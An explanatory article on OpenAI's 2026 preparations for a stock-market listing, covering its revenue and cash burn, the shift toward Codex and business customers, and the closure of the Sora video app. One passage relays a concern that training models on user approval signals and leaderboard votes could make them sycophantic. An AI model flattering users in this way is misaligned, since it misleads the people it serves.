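# OpenAI's 2026 restructuring before its stock-market listing, and the push to focus on ChatGPT

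## OpenAI's finances and its plan to sell shares to the public

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in late 2022. During 2026 it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Over the same period its leaders told staff to drop side projects, closed some products and absorbed others, and replaced much of the senior management. They also reportedly split up the Preparedness team, formed in 2023 to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. The coming share sale is the obvious explanation for all of these changes. Testing that explanation case by case requires knowing where OpenAI's money comes from, how fast the company spends it, and what investors expect to see and when.

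### What OpenAI sells, and who runs it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company in which investors hold shares, OpenAI Group PBC. "PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a US legal form whose directors weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' interests. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026), this arrangement dates from a 2025 recapitalisation, which simplified the structure and left the nonprofit with special governance rights over the business.

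OpenAI earns money from individual ChatGPT subscriptions, advertising in the chatbot, and contracts with businesses that buy AI tools for their staff or their own products. It also earns money from Codex, a coding agent that writes and changes software on a user's instructions. Codex is a main product in OpenAI's competition with Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers and executives founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude model. Sherwood News reported in the spring that OpenAI had spent the year promoting Codex and the company's larger supply of computing power, in the hope that both would bring in revenue, especially from businesses.

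Most of OpenAI's current revenue comes from business customers, its president, Greg Brockman, told a technology conference in California on 4 November (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). For years, outsiders judged the company by ChatGPT's weekly users, who now number about 1.2 billion, but an audience that large did not guarantee a large income. Much of what happened inside OpenAI in 2026 was an attempt to bring its income closer in line with the size of its audience.

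Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, and Sarah Friar is its chief financial officer. Brockman, one of the founders, runs the company day to day and answers only to Altman, according to the news site The Verge, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Fidji Simo ran the applications business until she went on medical leave in April. She stepped down in July and has since advised the company as a consultant.

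### The route to a listing

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before an IPO, a company such as OpenAI raises money in private rounds, selling shares at an agreed price to a limited group of funds, other companies and wealthy people. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. After an IPO, anyone can buy the shares on an exchange, and the valuation changes daily with the share price.

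To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The form describes the company's business, its accounts and the risks it faces. The company may first submit a draft confidentially. SEC staff send back questions and the company revises the draft, a process that can repeat several times. If the company decides to go ahead, it files the S-1 publicly, which is usually the first time outsiders can read its accounts in full. Executives and their bankers pitch the shares to large investors, collect orders and set a price. Once the SEC declares the registration effective, the company sells the shares and trading starts. The company can stop at any point before the sale, and The Energy Mag notes that a confidential S-1 does not commit it to an IPO.

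OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion in the spring of 2026. In April, Friar would not give the Associated Press a date for a listing, but she said the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company". Her example, in the agency's story carried by Fortune (2026), was that OpenAI was measuring revenue the way a listed company has to report it to the SEC. She also said that one reason to list is that public markets are much bigger than private ones.

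On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), is a few sentences long and unusually casual for a document of its kind. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, would probably be easier as a private company. The notice is short partly because OpenAI issued it under an SEC rule that allows a bare announcement of a planned offering but no sales pitch.

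Bonifacic (2026) noted in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that Anthropic had announced its own filing exactly a week earlier. By then Anthropic had also passed OpenAI in valuation, with RTTNews putting its latest at $965 billion. On the secondary market, where early investors and employees sell shares they already hold, The Paypers reported that Anthropic's valuation had risen 123% since the start of the year and OpenAI's about 11%.

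Press reports before the filing had suggested a listing as early as September 2026, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Confidentially Files For US IPO*. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman said publicly in November that the company still expected to be ready in 2027. At the start of December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had pushed the IPO to the first half of 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. OpenAI itself had never announced a date, so this was a delay only relative to the September date suggested in the press.

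At the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI was still a private company. It had submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC but had not published any accounts. Anthropic's shares had been trading since November.

### Revenue, and how to read it

Nearly every figure for OpenAI's sales in 2026 is annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not money already earned. At $50 billion annualised, a company takes in a little over $4 billion a month. OpenAI's figure combines subscription sales with a "yearly projection of recent product usage", as quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*. The usage projection is the less certain part. If a bank's programmers run up $1 million of metered use in a busy month, the projection counts it as $12 million, assuming the next eleven months will be just as busy.

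The main sources for the year are CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which repeats the Financial Times's figure for August, and The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which gives the figures for the autumn.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $24 billion | | worked back from the August figure |
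| August 2026 | about $40 billion | up about 67% | Financial Times, relayed by CTech |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | up about 25% | The Wall Street Journal |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | roughly flat; nearly 20% below target | The Wall Street Journal; target as relayed by other outlets |

For the first row, the Financial Times reported that $40 billion was more than 66% higher than the figure at the end of 2025, which implies an earlier figure of about $24 billion (40 divided by 1.66). The rise from $24 billion to $40 billion is 67%, and the rise from $40 billion to $50 billion is a further 25%.

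The target also has to be calculated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, wrote that the November figure was nearly 20% short. If $50 billion was slightly more than 80% of the target, the target was around $62 billion. Deutscher wrote instead that the company had expected nearly 20% more, which would put the target just under $60 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was therefore around $10 billion or $12 billion below target, depending on the wording used.

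Growth was much less even over the year than the table suggests. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors that its annualised revenue grew 77% in the third quarter, and 107% on the enterprise side (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). A 77% rise to $50 billion implies a rate of about $28 billion at the end of June. Parekh reports that the rate had risen 35% to just over $40 billion by late August, which implies about $30 billion at mid-year, so the two accounts roughly agree. OpenAI's revenue therefore grew slowly from January to June, very fast from July to September, and then hardly at all for two months. Parekh attributes the summer growth to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI priced well below Anthropic's best model. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately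 Needs Growth*, relays the Journal's sources, who blamed the stall on a disappointing launch for the newest model, GPT-6.2, and on customers who had not increased their spending.

Two flat months are not much of a trend, especially after a quarter like that one. A person close to OpenAI told the broadcaster CNBC that the company "believes broader trend lines remain strong", and a spokesman pointed to fast growth in advertising and new business in cybersecurity. But the plateau comes at a particularly bad time, because OpenAI is about to show its accounts to the public.

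In August the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $68 billion, but the figure that emerged in October was $50 billion. The gap reflects a difference in counting rather than a fall in revenue. An anonymous source told reporters that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, while the lower one was net. When another company sells access to OpenAI's models, a gross figure counts everything the customer pays and a net figure counts only what reaches OpenAI. The table above uses the lower series throughout.

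### The comparison with Anthropic

The source explained the $68 billion by saying that OpenAI wanted a number more directly comparable with Anthropic's. Constantin reports that Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. For August, CTech compares OpenAI's $40 billion with an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic, while Parekh uses $65 billion, the level Anthropic announced for July. The lower estimate may be older, but Anthropic was ahead on either number. If the $68 billion was calculated on Anthropic's basis, however, the two companies were roughly level in August, and much of the gap comes from differences in accounting. Published accounts from both companies would settle the question, but only Anthropic has had to produce them.

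The gap in losses is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter alone, more than Anthropic has lost since it was founded, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

### Cash, and the round that would not close

According to Constantin, OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, an average of $3.75 billion a month. Private investors have to cover that shortfall until the company lists its shares.

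In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it cut the goal to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and extended the deadline for the rest. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, quotes an adviser who described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors and had not found one wealthy client interested in the round. At the 2026 rate of spending, $11 billion would last about three months and $20 billion a little over five.

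Investors have not deserted OpenAI. A price of $1.25 trillion is still 47% above the spring valuation, and AI companies generally had a poor autumn. Landymore reports that investors complained about how fast OpenAI used up cash and how hard it was to see into its finances. They could also now buy shares in Anthropic, whose IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. That was below the $2 trillion first expected, but the IPO still raised a record sum, which Landymore puts at $81 billion and Faisal at more than $100 billion. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times.

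The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power at $600 billion, twelve times its annualised revenue in November. That spring, the Journal had reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users, including a goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. According to Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*, the Journal also reported that Friar had told other leaders she was worried OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait".

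OpenAI has said very little of this on the record. It announced the filing and said that its enterprise revenue rate doubled in the third quarter. Brockman said that the company should be ready to list in 2027 and that most of its revenue comes from businesses. The $50 billion figure also came from OpenAI, but in a private presentation that a source described to reporters. The revenue target, the cash burn, the quarterly loss and the terms of the funding round come from press reports, mostly citing anonymous sources. Outsiders can't check any of them against published accounts until the S-1 becomes public.

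### Why a listing changes incentives

Going public would first change what OpenAI has to publish. A private company can choose which figures to release and how to define them, as OpenAI did when it switched between gross and net revenue. A listed company has to report its revenue and losses under common accounting rules, so investors can compare each quarter with the last. Outsiders can then ask about projects that cost a lot and earn nothing.

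Shareholders also ask about a public company's results every quarter. On 4 December, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia fell almost 8% after the news site Semafor reported that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its third-quarter accounts. Deutscher describes the fall as part of a wider sell-off to which the news about OpenAI's revenue also contributed, so the filing was not the only cause, but the prospect of a late filing was enough to worry shareholders. Brockman gave staff this reason in his 3 December memo about revenue, writing that as a public company OpenAI would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics".

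The third pressure is comparison with Anthropic. With Anthropic listed, fund managers can compare the two companies' growth and losses and buy shares in whichever is better value. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares yet, but investors already sell shares in its suppliers and backers instead. SoftBank, which owns about 11% of OpenAI, fell 9.9% in Tokyo after the revenue report in April. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12% in a day after the December report.

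Most of the pressure on OpenAI would exist without an IPO. A company that burns $3.75 billion a month has to satisfy whoever funds it, and the private investors who balked this autumn asked about cash and transparency, much as public investors would. Competition from Anthropic for business customers would also push OpenAI towards coding tools and enterprise sales. The Foundation's control limits the influence of public shareholders, who could not simply vote the mission away, though they could still sell their shares.

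In the cases that follow, "commercial pressure" can mean at least three things: a shortage of cash, a rival that was winning the better customers, and the approach of a public listing. These overlapped for most of 2026 and are hard to separate, though the dates help a little. OpenAI's leaders began telling staff to concentrate on the main business in December 2025, six months before the company announced its filing, and the worry they voiced then was about competitors.

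## What staff were told to focus on, December 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI's leaders twice told staff to narrow their focus that winter. On 1 December 2025, Altman, who was worried about Google, sent a memo declaring a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT. A little over three months later, Simo, who was worried about Anthropic and wanted more business customers, told a company-wide meeting that too many other projects were getting in the way. Later press accounts often merge the two into a single order to focus, and so miss the shift from improving the chatbot to winning business customers. The wording of both comes from reporters who obtained the memo and parts of Simo's remarks.

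### Altman's "code red" memo

Google released its Gemini 3 model about two weeks before the memo and immediately added it to its search engine. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports 650 million monthly users for Gemini that October, against 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's lead was larger than these figures suggest, because monthly counts include occasional users whom weekly counts mostly miss. But Gemini 3 outperformed ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The week before the code red, Altman had warned staff of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds".

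Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI's urgency scale ran from yellow to orange to red. It had previously declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Critics had complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, felt colder, helped less with simple tasks and was too cautious.

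"We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote in the December memo. He asked for a chatbot that could answer a wider range of questions, respond faster and more reliably, and adapt better to each user, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) also lists image generation, where Google's Nano Banana tool had been attracting users. A source told Bloomberg that Altman had called for a "surge", but Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also reports that he did not specify exactly which fixes should come first. These accounts are consistent if Altman named the areas to improve and left the details to the teams.

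A second Journal report, a week later, was more specific about method. According to Tangermann's account of it in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman wanted "better use of user signals", meaning that OpenAI would train its models more on how ordinary users respond to them. He also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Both measures reward answers that people like, which is an obvious thing to optimise for a company trying to keep its users from leaving for Gemini. Tangermann worries that a model trained this way may become more sycophantic, because people also like flattery.

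To free up people and computing power, Altman delayed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, an assistant that prepares a personal briefing each morning. By the end of December, the Journal had also reported that teams were to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman pauses OpenAI projects to strengthen ChatGPT* (2025). Eight weeks from the code red memo was 26 January. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Altman meant to end the delayed projects permanently.

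Altman delayed advertising even though OpenAI was losing money and needed new sources of income, so a search for revenue does not easily explain the memo. His reasons were still commercial. Ads might have pushed users to other chatbots just as Google was gaining on OpenAI, and Goldman notes that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion, which would have been harder with a shrinking audience. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, defended the code red at a conference on 9 December, saying that much of it was about pushing "the rate at which we see improvement in focus areas" (Fortune, 2025).

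OpenAI shipped new models that winter but was less disciplined about side projects. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* observes that new launches seemed to continue at a fast pace after the memo.

### The March meeting

Simo spoke in the week of 9 March 2026, and the Journal broke the story on Monday, 16 March. Reuters relayed it that day in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026), but warned that it could not verify the report. OpenAI declined to comment, according to a later version of the Reuters story (Arámburo, 2026). The Information published its own report of the meeting the same night, and CNBC obtained a partial transcript, so the account does not depend on the Journal alone.

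Simo warned staff that OpenAI could lose its chance if it let itself be "distracted by side quests", a video-game term for optional tasks outside the main story. She said they had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were reviewing which areas to give lower priority, and staff would hear the results over the coming weeks.

The Journal described the new focus as coding and business users, and the rival was now Anthropic. Quartz reports that Simo called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call". Anthropic had taken on far fewer projects than OpenAI, staying out of image, audio and video generation and concentrating on Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. Simo told staff that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", though she was wary of the label. Tangermann, in *Panicked OpenAI Execs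 Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*, quotes her next sentence as "I don't think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense." The version in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) lacks "I don't think", which reverses the meaning.

Simo told staff that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" towards productivity and would get there by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool", according to CNBC's transcript, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* summarises. The aim was to turn the chatbot's roughly 900 million users into "high-compute users". Such users give ChatGPT tasks like a day's programming or a long report, which take far more computing power than a request for a recipe and which OpenAI can charge for.

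OpenAI made the same connection publicly in a post on its business products, arguing that ChatGPT was so widely used that employees "already know how to work with it" before their company bought anything. This is a sales argument, but it explains how Simo could push for business customers without giving up on ChatGPT.

She did not say what counted as a side quest. Tech Brew's list for that week includes Sora's social feed, the Atlas browser, shopping tools, ChatGPT Health, the devices OpenAI was developing with the designer Jony Ive, and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Altman had earlier likened pursuing such projects to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company. Current and former employees told the Journal that leaders moved computing power between teams at short notice and that the strategy was hard to follow. The Sora team sat in the research department even though it ran one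 of OpenAI's most prominent consumer products.

Some of the retreat had started before Simo spoke. The Information had reported a couple of weeks earlier that OpenAI was backing away from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT. But Altman quickly denied rumours that he might close the hardware operation, and Tech Brew noted that the adult mode was still going ahead. On 2 April, Simo announced that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a talk show. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) mentions the purchase directly after her warning about side quests. A talk show doesn't obviously fit with coding or enterprise sales, so either the rule had exceptions or leaders were applying it mainly to projects that used a lot of computing power.

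### Altman's order or Simo's?

In August 2026, five months after the meeting, the Financial Times gave a different account of the instruction. It reported that Altman had asked staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT and on competing with Anthropic for enterprise customers. Many later summaries draw on this article, and *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, a Chinese news site's technology desk, relays it at length.

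Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) cites the same Financial Times article but says Altman asked employees to focus on the "core ChatGPT business", without mentioning the second aim, enterprise customers. That summary suggests OpenAI spent 2026 improving a consumer chatbot, which makes it hard to understand why its leaders kept promoting a coding agent. In March, some outlets had instead left out the consumer aim. Calcalist's *Code red* described the shift as coming "at the expense of the consumer market", which doesn't fit what Simo said about ChatGPT's users.

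The Financial Times account, at least as relayed, gives no date for Altman's request. It seems to combine the December and March instructions, since the part about ChatGPT matches Altman's December memo and the part about Anthropic matches Simo's March meeting. Crediting Altman is reasonable because he wrote the first instruction and was choosing the cuts under the second. But the phrase "side quests" was Simo's, and Axios credited her with it in April. She had given up her full-time job by August, which may be why a one-line summary of the background named only Altman.

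The August article also mentioned the request to drop sidelines immediately after OpenAI's explanation that the summer's executive departures were part of streamlining the organisation before its IPO. In the quotations reporters published from December and March, Altman and Simo talked about Google, Anthropic and the product, and neither mentioned a listing. The IPO may still have been a motive, because OpenAI's leaders had a listing in mind by March, when CNBC's source said it could come by the fourth quarter, and a company can have a reason that it doesn't give its staff. Competition, the reason they did give, continued to shape decisions after Simo stepped down. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), a source describes Brockman that August as building a leadership team to get past Anthropic in enterprise adoption.

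### Did OpenAI shelve Pulse, a health agent and advertising in March?

*OpenAI Drops 'Side Projects' to Go All-In on Coding and Enterprise* (Editor J, 2026) is much more definite than the other accounts of the March meeting. It describes three projects as "confirmed as shelved": Pulse, a medical agent and advertising tools. Leaders had supposedly paused the advertising work in December, resumed it in January and stopped it again in March.

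This is probably a mistake. All three items are on the list of projects Altman delayed in December. Reuters reported that in March the executives were still deciding what to cut and had not told staff, so there was nothing yet to confirm. That same week, Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI had recently put ads in the free version of ChatGPT. It did not suggest that OpenAI was withdrawing them, and advertising kept growing during the year. Editor J also wrongly calls Chen the chief technology officer.

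The evidence that OpenAI did not shelve these projects is strongest for advertising. For Pulse and the health agent, the only evidence is that no other account of the March meeting describes OpenAI shelving them. One or both may have lost staff or computing power that spring without anyone reporting it.

### Codex users and market shares

Simo and the press cited two kinds of figures to support the change, one of which was the growth of Codex. In March Simo posted on X that the coding agent had passed two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January, which implies about half a million at the start of the year. OpenAI later put the growth at more than fivefold. These are the company's own counts, and rapid percentage growth is easier from a small base. At two million, Codex had about one user for every 450 ChatGPT users.

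Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026) puts Codex's annualised revenue at just over $1 billion in early 2026, or about $500 for each of those two million weekly users. OpenAI had predicted nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT for 2025, or about $12 per weekly user. The dates don't match exactly, and these figures are revenue rather than profit, which matters because heavy users also cost more to serve. Even so, revenue per user differed by about forty times, a gap that would still be large if the estimates were well off, and it explains why Simo wanted to turn casual users into heavy ones. Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion, was earning over twice as much as Codex.

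The other numbers were market shares. Tech Newsday wrote in March that Anthropic "now holds" an estimated 40% of the enterprise AI market and that OpenAI's share had fallen to 27%, but it did not say who made the estimate. The same figures appear in *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report published on 9 December 2025 by Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The figures were three months old when Simo's remarks became public.

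Menlo discloses its investment in Anthropic by marking that company's name, but not OpenAI's, with an asterisk. TechBriefly (2025) describes Menlo's stake as substantial and built up over several funding rounds. Menlo therefore gains if customers and other investors believe Anthropic is winning.

Menlo's 27% figure approximates OpenAI's share of business spending on APIs, which let a customer's own software send requests to a model for a charge per use. It leaves out a part of the business market where OpenAI was strong, the subscriptions that employees use directly. Menlo counts those under a separate heading, with $7.2 billion of spending, and names ChatGPT Enterprise among the leaders there. The 27% comes from a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at US businesses, which Menlo and an independent research firm ran between 7 and 25 November 2025. Respondents reported how much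 of their AI work ran on each company's models. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each customer's use and checked them against published financial figures where it could.

*2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), which Menlo published in July, gave an earlier estimate based on a survey of only 150 people. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the three named companies.

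| Supplier | 2023 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 23% | 12% |

On these estimates, OpenAI's share had fallen by nearly half by the middle of 2025. It then rose by two points, which is too small a change to mean much given how different the two surveys' samples were. Anthropic's gains in the second half of the year came from smaller suppliers, not from OpenAI. The figures therefore support Simo's view that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with businesses, but they are poor evidence that OpenAI was still losing share when she spoke.

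Menlo's December report puts Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. Editor J understates Anthropic's lead by using 42%, Menlo's figure from six months earlier.

Customer data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, pointed the same way as Menlo's. In a newsletter of 22 March, the technology analyst Evans (2026) noted that the data suggested Anthropic was quickly taking enterprise share from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the sample was too small, and compared using it to judging the world lemon market from a "kid's lemonade stand". Evans admitted to having had the same doubt. Later revenue figures, which put Anthropic ahead from the second quarter, are better evidence than either dataset, but OpenAI's leaders didn't have them in March.

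### Was it right to concentrate?

Evans was unimpressed by the new strategy and headed his item "OpenAI re-re-refocuses". He considered frontier models commodities because, although they are very hard to make, they are similar enough that customers can switch between suppliers. A company selling them needs another advantage, such as a product that people are reluctant to leave. Evans saw OpenAI's browser, video app, devices and other projects as experiments in finding one. Stopping them does not give OpenAI that advantage, and he thought nobody yet knew what it could be.

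Two analysts who spoke to Tech Brew started from a similar premise but reached the opposite conclusion. Mitch Ashley of the Futurum Group said that "consumer AI is commoditizing fast" and that lasting revenue is in enterprise. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner argued that business contracts are larger and more predictable, and that the return on a coding tool is easier to see. A firm can compare what its programmers finish with and without the tool, which isn't possible for a social feed of generated videos. Evans's objection still applies because businesses can also switch model suppliers, but moving work built around a coding agent probably takes longer than changing a consumer habit.

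OpenAI's own case rested largely on computing power. According to a Financial Times report that Evans cites, in the week after the Journal's story the company was planning to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, across every function. It was hardly narrowing its ambitions, but it could hire people faster than it could get data centres. Every video that Sora made used processors that Codex could have used. Brockman gave a technical reason for favouring Codex in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz. He believed that text models would lead all the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If he is right, the coding agent and the research programme need the same models, and money spent on one helps the other.

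Simo made a more modest case on X after the Journal reported, on 19 or 20 March, that OpenAI would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser in one desktop application. She confirmed the plan and wrote that companies go through phases of exploration and of refocusing, and that when new bets start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", it is important to double down on them. This partly answers Evans, since it implies that the experiments had found something worth pursuing. But coding was hardly new to OpenAI, which had sold developers access to its models since 2020 and released its first coding tool, also called Codex, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It took Anthropic's success to move coding back to the centre of the company's plans. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Altman told TIME in August, "We clearly had some missteps as a company," and named product direction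 as one of them.

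## Sora, the video application

Sora was the first large product that OpenAI cut after Simo's warning about side quests. The company announced the closure on 24 March 2026, about two weeks after she spoke. Sora was both a family of AI models that turn a written description into a short video and the app OpenAI built around them, where people made clips and scrolled through other people's.

Researchers Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles started the Sora project after joining OpenAI in early 2023. They wanted to build models that could simulate the physical world and saw video generation as a way to do that, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation that gives the fullest account of Sora's last months. OpenAI previewed the first model in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. Brooks later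 left for Google DeepMind and then Meta. Meta also tried to hire Peebles in the spring of 2025, but OpenAI kept him with a raise. He then oversaw a new video model and the consumer app.

### The app's rise and decline

OpenAI launched the app at the end of September 2025, together with the Sora 2 model, which it said might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the original ChatGPT. Users could scan their faces to appear in clips, and could let other people use their likeness. OpenAI hoped to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok and YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). Although the app was invitation-only, it topped Apple's App Store within a week and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

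Downloads peaked in November. The figures below are estimates by Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. The February figure instead comes from ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* and may not be strictly comparable, because ContentGrip's November figure is slightly higher than Neowin's.

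| Month | Estimated downloads (millions) | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 | launched on the last day of the month |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | five times as many |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | up 28% |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | down 32% |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | down 45% |
| February 2026 | 1.1 | slightly down |

The Sora app had about 9.6 million downloads by the end of January but kept only a small fraction of those users. Similarweb, which estimates internet traffic, put the number of users at roughly a million soon after launch and below 500,000 in the following months, according to Jin and Toonkel. They don't say whether these figures are daily or monthly, but the fraction is small either way.

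### Why video takes so much computing power

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sora instead uses a diffusion transformer, which Peebles contrasts with language models in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. For video, it has to do this across the whole clip to keep the frames consistent, so that a ball that leaves someone's hand in one frame is in the right place in the next. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 240 pictures, and the model processes all of them at every step.

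Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes in November 2025 that he estimated a ten-second Sora clip cost OpenAI about $1.30 to generate. According to Windows Central, he assumed that each clip takes about 40 minutes of work by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, and that renting one costs just under $2 an hour. OpenAI was charging developers $1 for a clip of that length, so if the estimate is right, it was losing money on each one even before staff costs.

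Forbes then estimated that the app cost OpenAI $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. At $1.30 a clip, this implies about 11.5 million clips a day, or two to three for each of the 4.5 million people Forbes thought had the app. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many clips people made. The estimate also dates from the month when downloads peaked, but Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) still gave it as the app's daily cost the following March.

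The later figure is much lower. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. The figure comes from this one anonymous source and describes a loss, although The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports it as an operating cost. The two estimates can be reconciled. At Mathivanan's price, a million dollars pays for about 770,000 clips, which is a plausible number per day for an app with fewer than 500,000 users.

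### How OpenAI closed it

The announcement on 24 March gave no closing dates, but OpenAI later set them in a help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026. Developers could keep using the models through the API until 24 September. Users could export their videos before OpenAI deleted them, and could spend any leftover credits on Codex. OpenAI also dropped video generation from its plans for ChatGPT.

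On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson said the Sora team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics" (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Robots need to predict what will happen when they push or drop something, and a model that has learned to produce realistic video has partly learned to make such predictions.

OpenAI kept working on Sora until just before it announced the closure. On 12 March, in the same week as Simo's meeting, it gave developers longer clips and higher resolution, and on 19 March it added an editor to the app, according to TechInformed. It published a post about Sora's safety standards on 23 March. Some of the team learned of the closure only the next morning. Executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora*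 (2026), so the leadership seems to have kept the discussion from the people building the product.

### The Disney agreement

In December 2025, the month of Altman's code red memo, OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year agreement. Disney would license more than 200 characters for use in Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would pay no cash fee for the characters, and the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney also planned to show selected Sora clips on Disney+, build products on OpenAI's models and give ChatGPT to its employees.

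No money was ever transferred. Two people told Reuters that the investment had not closed by March, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports the same from a separate source.

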